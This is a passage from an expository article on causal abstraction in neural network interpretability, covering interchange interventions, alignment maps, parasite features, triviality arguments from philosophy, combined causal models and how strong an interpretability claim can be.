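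On a version of this network with random weights, the most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80%. But the IIA for one candidate procedure, which starts by storing the first object's identity, stayed near 50% with every map, even though the network's activations seem to contain that identity. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were not flexible enough to use it. A map that exists in theory can therefore be hard to find.

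They also tested the Pythia language models on indirect object identification. The candidate procedure records whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. Using non-linear maps, they aligned this procedure perfectly with untrained models of every size they tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because they don't solve the task.

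Running an untrained model normally would expose the false result, because φ has no effect when nothing is swapped. A trained model gives the right answers in normal runs, so the same kind of false result would be much harder to notice.

Linear maps, by contrast, approached perfect alignment in the 410-million-parameter model only once training was complete, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. That makes a good linear alignment more informative than a good non-linear one. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument, and the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may have been contributing to the answers.

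A map can also be tested on new inputs. The map in the proof relies on complete information about the inputs and the network, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from examples or that it will work on new ones. The learned maps worked on new prompts made from familiar names, but the IIA was low when the prompts used names that were not in the maps' training data. A researcher who held out prompts but not names would have missed this failure.

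### Linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that restricting the map to linear functions doesn't completely remove the problem. Its example is a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, so it continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". One direction in the model's activations controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Another records whether the subject is male or female, but the model doesn't use it to choose the verb.

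A search could combine the gender and number directions. Suppose the model stores gender as −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and number as −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man next to the counter" has the activation (−2, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" has (2, −1). Replacing only the man's component along the diagonal halfway between the two axes with the woman's adds (2, 2) to the man's activation. This gives (0, 1), so the model writes "are". The swap makes it look as if the model picks a plural verb because the subject is a woman.

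They call such a combination a parasite feature. It resembles the interpretability illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, except that the patch in that illusion switches on a normally inactive direction, while the direction that controls the verb here is active in ordinary use. Showing that later components read this direction therefore wouldn't expose the mistake. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, distributed alignment search found parasite features when it used linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

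The error in the example with the counter is fairly easy to catch. An unpatched model writes "The woman next to the counter is", which contradicts the supposed procedure. Patching the whole activation also reveals the error, because it gives (2, −1) and the model still writes "is". Testing new words would not reveal it if the model stores the gender of "aunt" in the same way as that of "woman", because the diagonal direction will then work for "aunt" as well. Generalising to new inputs is a useful requirement, but a parasite feature can meet it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues conclude that matching a procedure under intervention is necessary but not sufficient, even with rotations.

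### A rock that does arithmetic

Geiger, Harding and Icard trace a version of this problem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992. Both objected to the idea that a physical system carries out a computation whenever we can map its states onto the computation's states, because almost any system would then carry out almost any computation.

Suppose we measure a cooling rock's temperature at three moments and label the readings 13, 16 and 33. Under these labels, the rock passes through the same values, in the same order, as the arithmetic procedure does on the input (3, 4, 5, 2). The rock only cooled, and the values match because we chose the labels afterwards.

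David Chalmers replied that a matching sequence of states isn't enough. The system must also have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation, and these must affect one another as the computation requires. The rock fails this test because, if we had warmed it to a temperature we had labelled 15, it would not have gone on to a temperature labelled 26.

An interchange intervention checks roughly whether the network's parts affect one another as the procedure requires. The theorem about unrestricted maps is a problem for this test because it shows that the parts do meet this requirement if we define them in a sufficiently contrived way. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument, because it applies even when we demand the right effects under intervention.

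### Implementation relative to a class of translations

Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore make the choice of translation part of the definition. A translation is an invertible function that re-expresses a system in different variables, such as a rotation of a network's activations. They say that a system implements a procedure under translation if, after some translation from a permitted class, its variables can be grouped into those of the procedure, with matching effects under intervention. A network can therefore implement a procedure when all translations are permitted but not when only linear ones are.

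They illustrate this with the small circuit from the first section, in which C compares the results of B₁ and B₂. A second circuit computes B₁ in the same way, but a variable D computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D. No part of this second circuit compares only the last two inputs.

On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the second circuit has B₁ = 1 and D = 0. We can define B₂ as 1 if B₁ and D are equal and 0 otherwise, which gives the correct value of 0. This definition works for every input, so we can translate the second circuit into the first. But to imitate a change to B₁ alone, we must both fix B₁ and rewrite the rule that computes D. It seems wrong to say that the second circuit first compares each pair and then compares the results.

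Geiger, Harding and Icard would still call it an implementation if the permitted class includes such translations. With the translation, we can in principle control the system by changing the procedure's variables one at a time, and they think a minimal notion of implementation should require no more than this. They even suggest reading the theorem's proof as a recipe for gaining such control. In their view, the second circuit lacks a good explanation.

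The difference matters when we want to predict new behaviour. We need such predictions because researchers observe only a small sample of what a system does, they often care how it will behave after more training, and most tasks have no exact boundary. Suppose a child can solve the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces. If she does it by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, she should also manage with arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, we were wrong about how she was solving the task. A contrived translation made for the original pictures gives no reason to expect either result.

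Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a study in which researchers located variables with linear translations and used them to predict how a language model would handle changed versions of a task. For example, the price-range task might use Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. This suggests that linear translations often pick out something the model itself relies on, but Geiger and his coauthors expect the appropriate class of translations to vary between kinds of systems and tasks.

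They also play down the theorem by saying that such maps were strikingly hard to learn. That was true for the procedure that stores the first object, but not for the others that Sutter and colleagues tested, and some of those maps fitted perfectly. The argument from prediction is stronger because it doesn't depend on how hard the maps are to find. The maps that fitted familiar names failed on new ones.

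Mistakes can also provide evidence. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt the condition that a part of a system represents something only if it can also misrepresent it. In the arithmetic example, suppose a network answers 26 on the input (3, 4, 5), where the right answer is 16. If it follows the step-by-step procedure and only its first step went wrong, the site for s₂ should hold 5, 15, 25, 35 or 45, since these are the only running values from which the remaining step gives 26. Finding 13 there would mean that the error arose later or that the network doesn't use the site in the claimed way.

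### Agreement on some swaps

Most real results fall short of the perfect or near-perfect matches discussed so far. An IIA of 70% might mean that a procedure describes the network exactly on 84% of inputs, if a swap succeeds only when the procedure describes the network on both the base and the source (0.84² ≈ 0.7). It might also mean that the procedure is wrong on every input and happens to give the network's answer on 70% of the swaps.

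Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tried to separate these possibilities. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it did perfectly. They used distributed alignment search in each layer to look for the individual numbers, the sum of each pair, and the sum of all three.

In layers 1 to 4, each number could be located separately, so the model had not yet added anything. By layer 11, only the full sum could be located. No layer in between clearly showed that the model had added two numbers but not the third. In those layers, the procedures that add one pair first all reached intermediate scores. The one that starts with the first two numbers scored highest among them, probably because the model reads left to right and can combine those two before it reaches the third.

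The procedure with the full sum as its intermediate value had a perfect IIA in every layer, including those where the model had added nothing. We learn almost nothing from this score, because swapping everything that determines the answer produces the source's answer whether the site holds a finished sum or three separate numbers. Pîslar and colleagues call this procedure the trivial model.

### Different procedures for different inputs

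Pîslar and colleagues propose that a network may be at different points in its computation for different inputs, even in the same layer. They therefore define a combined causal model, which assigns each input to one of several procedures. For example, a network that adds three numbers might start with the first two when the first number is at most 3, start with the last two when it is from 4 to 6, and add all three at once when it is larger.

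To find such a combination, they test swaps between all pairs of inputs. For each procedure, they collect the largest set of inputs they can find in which the share of successful swaps stays above a chosen level. They assign the largest of these sets to its procedure, remove those inputs and repeat. They assign any remaining inputs to the trivial model. The strength of the combined model is the share of inputs assigned to non-trivial procedures.

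Agreement trades off against strength. A researcher can always reach perfect agreement by assigning every input to the trivial model, but the strength is then zero. Assigning every input to one detailed procedure gives full strength but usually lower agreement. In layer 7 of the addition model, combinations covered more inputs than single procedures when the required IIA was 90% or higher. At 80%, single procedures covered just as many.

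The second task had only 64 inputs, logical formulas such as "not (not X and Y)". The model could work from the inside out or first rewrite the formula as "X or not Y". In layer 10, one combination of two procedures covered 75% of the formulas with perfect agreement, and another covered 88%. Individually, the procedures in these combinations covered at most half of the formulas.

Part of this gain comes from how the method chooses inputs. It assigns an input to a procedure because the swaps succeeded on that input, so the agreement is bound to look good on those inputs. We could use a simple rule, such as "the first number is at most 3", to predict which procedure to expect on a new input and then test that prediction, but we can't do this with a list of inputs that happened to work. Combined models are therefore most useful for finding a rule, which then needs its own test on inputs outside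 the search.

### Stating the range of a claim

Any claim about a procedure should specify which inputs it covers. The evidence for a staged calculation in the model with hidden thoughts came from short arithmetic problems, and the description "one level per layer" fit the tree-searching transformer well only on short paths.

Researchers should also state which network a claim covers. Two networks trained on the same modular addition task can use different methods, known as the clock and the pizza, so a pass on one is weak evidence about the other. Further training can also change a network's method. Finally, researchers should state which alignment maps the test allowed, because passing with a rotation is a very different result from passing with an unrestricted map.

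The table orders claims about the arithmetic task from weakest to strongest. Each claim also needs the evidence in the rows above it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The value is present | A simple probe reads s₂ on new inputs, far better than the same probe does from the raw inputs or from an untrained network | Whether the network uses s₂ |
| The site matters | Replacing the site's whole activation changes the answer | Which of the site's contents has the effect |
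| The network uses the value | Swapping s₂ gives the predicted answer with a simple map, on inputs unlike those in the search, and two inputs with the same s₂ are interchangeable at the site | Which later stage uses s₂ |
| One stage feeds the next | Changing s₂ changes s₃ by the predicted amount, and holding s₃ at its old value restores the original answer | Whether other components do part of the work |
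| The stages account for the behaviour | The answers survive when researchers replace everything that the procedure treats as irrelevant, and the whole chain matches as well as the single stages do | Whether another procedure would pass the same tests |
| The network follows this procedure, in this order, on these inputs | Rivals with the same normal answers, such as a parallel scan, fail on a fresh sample of the stated inputs, while the procedure passes | Other inputs, other trained networks, and rivals that nobody has thought of |
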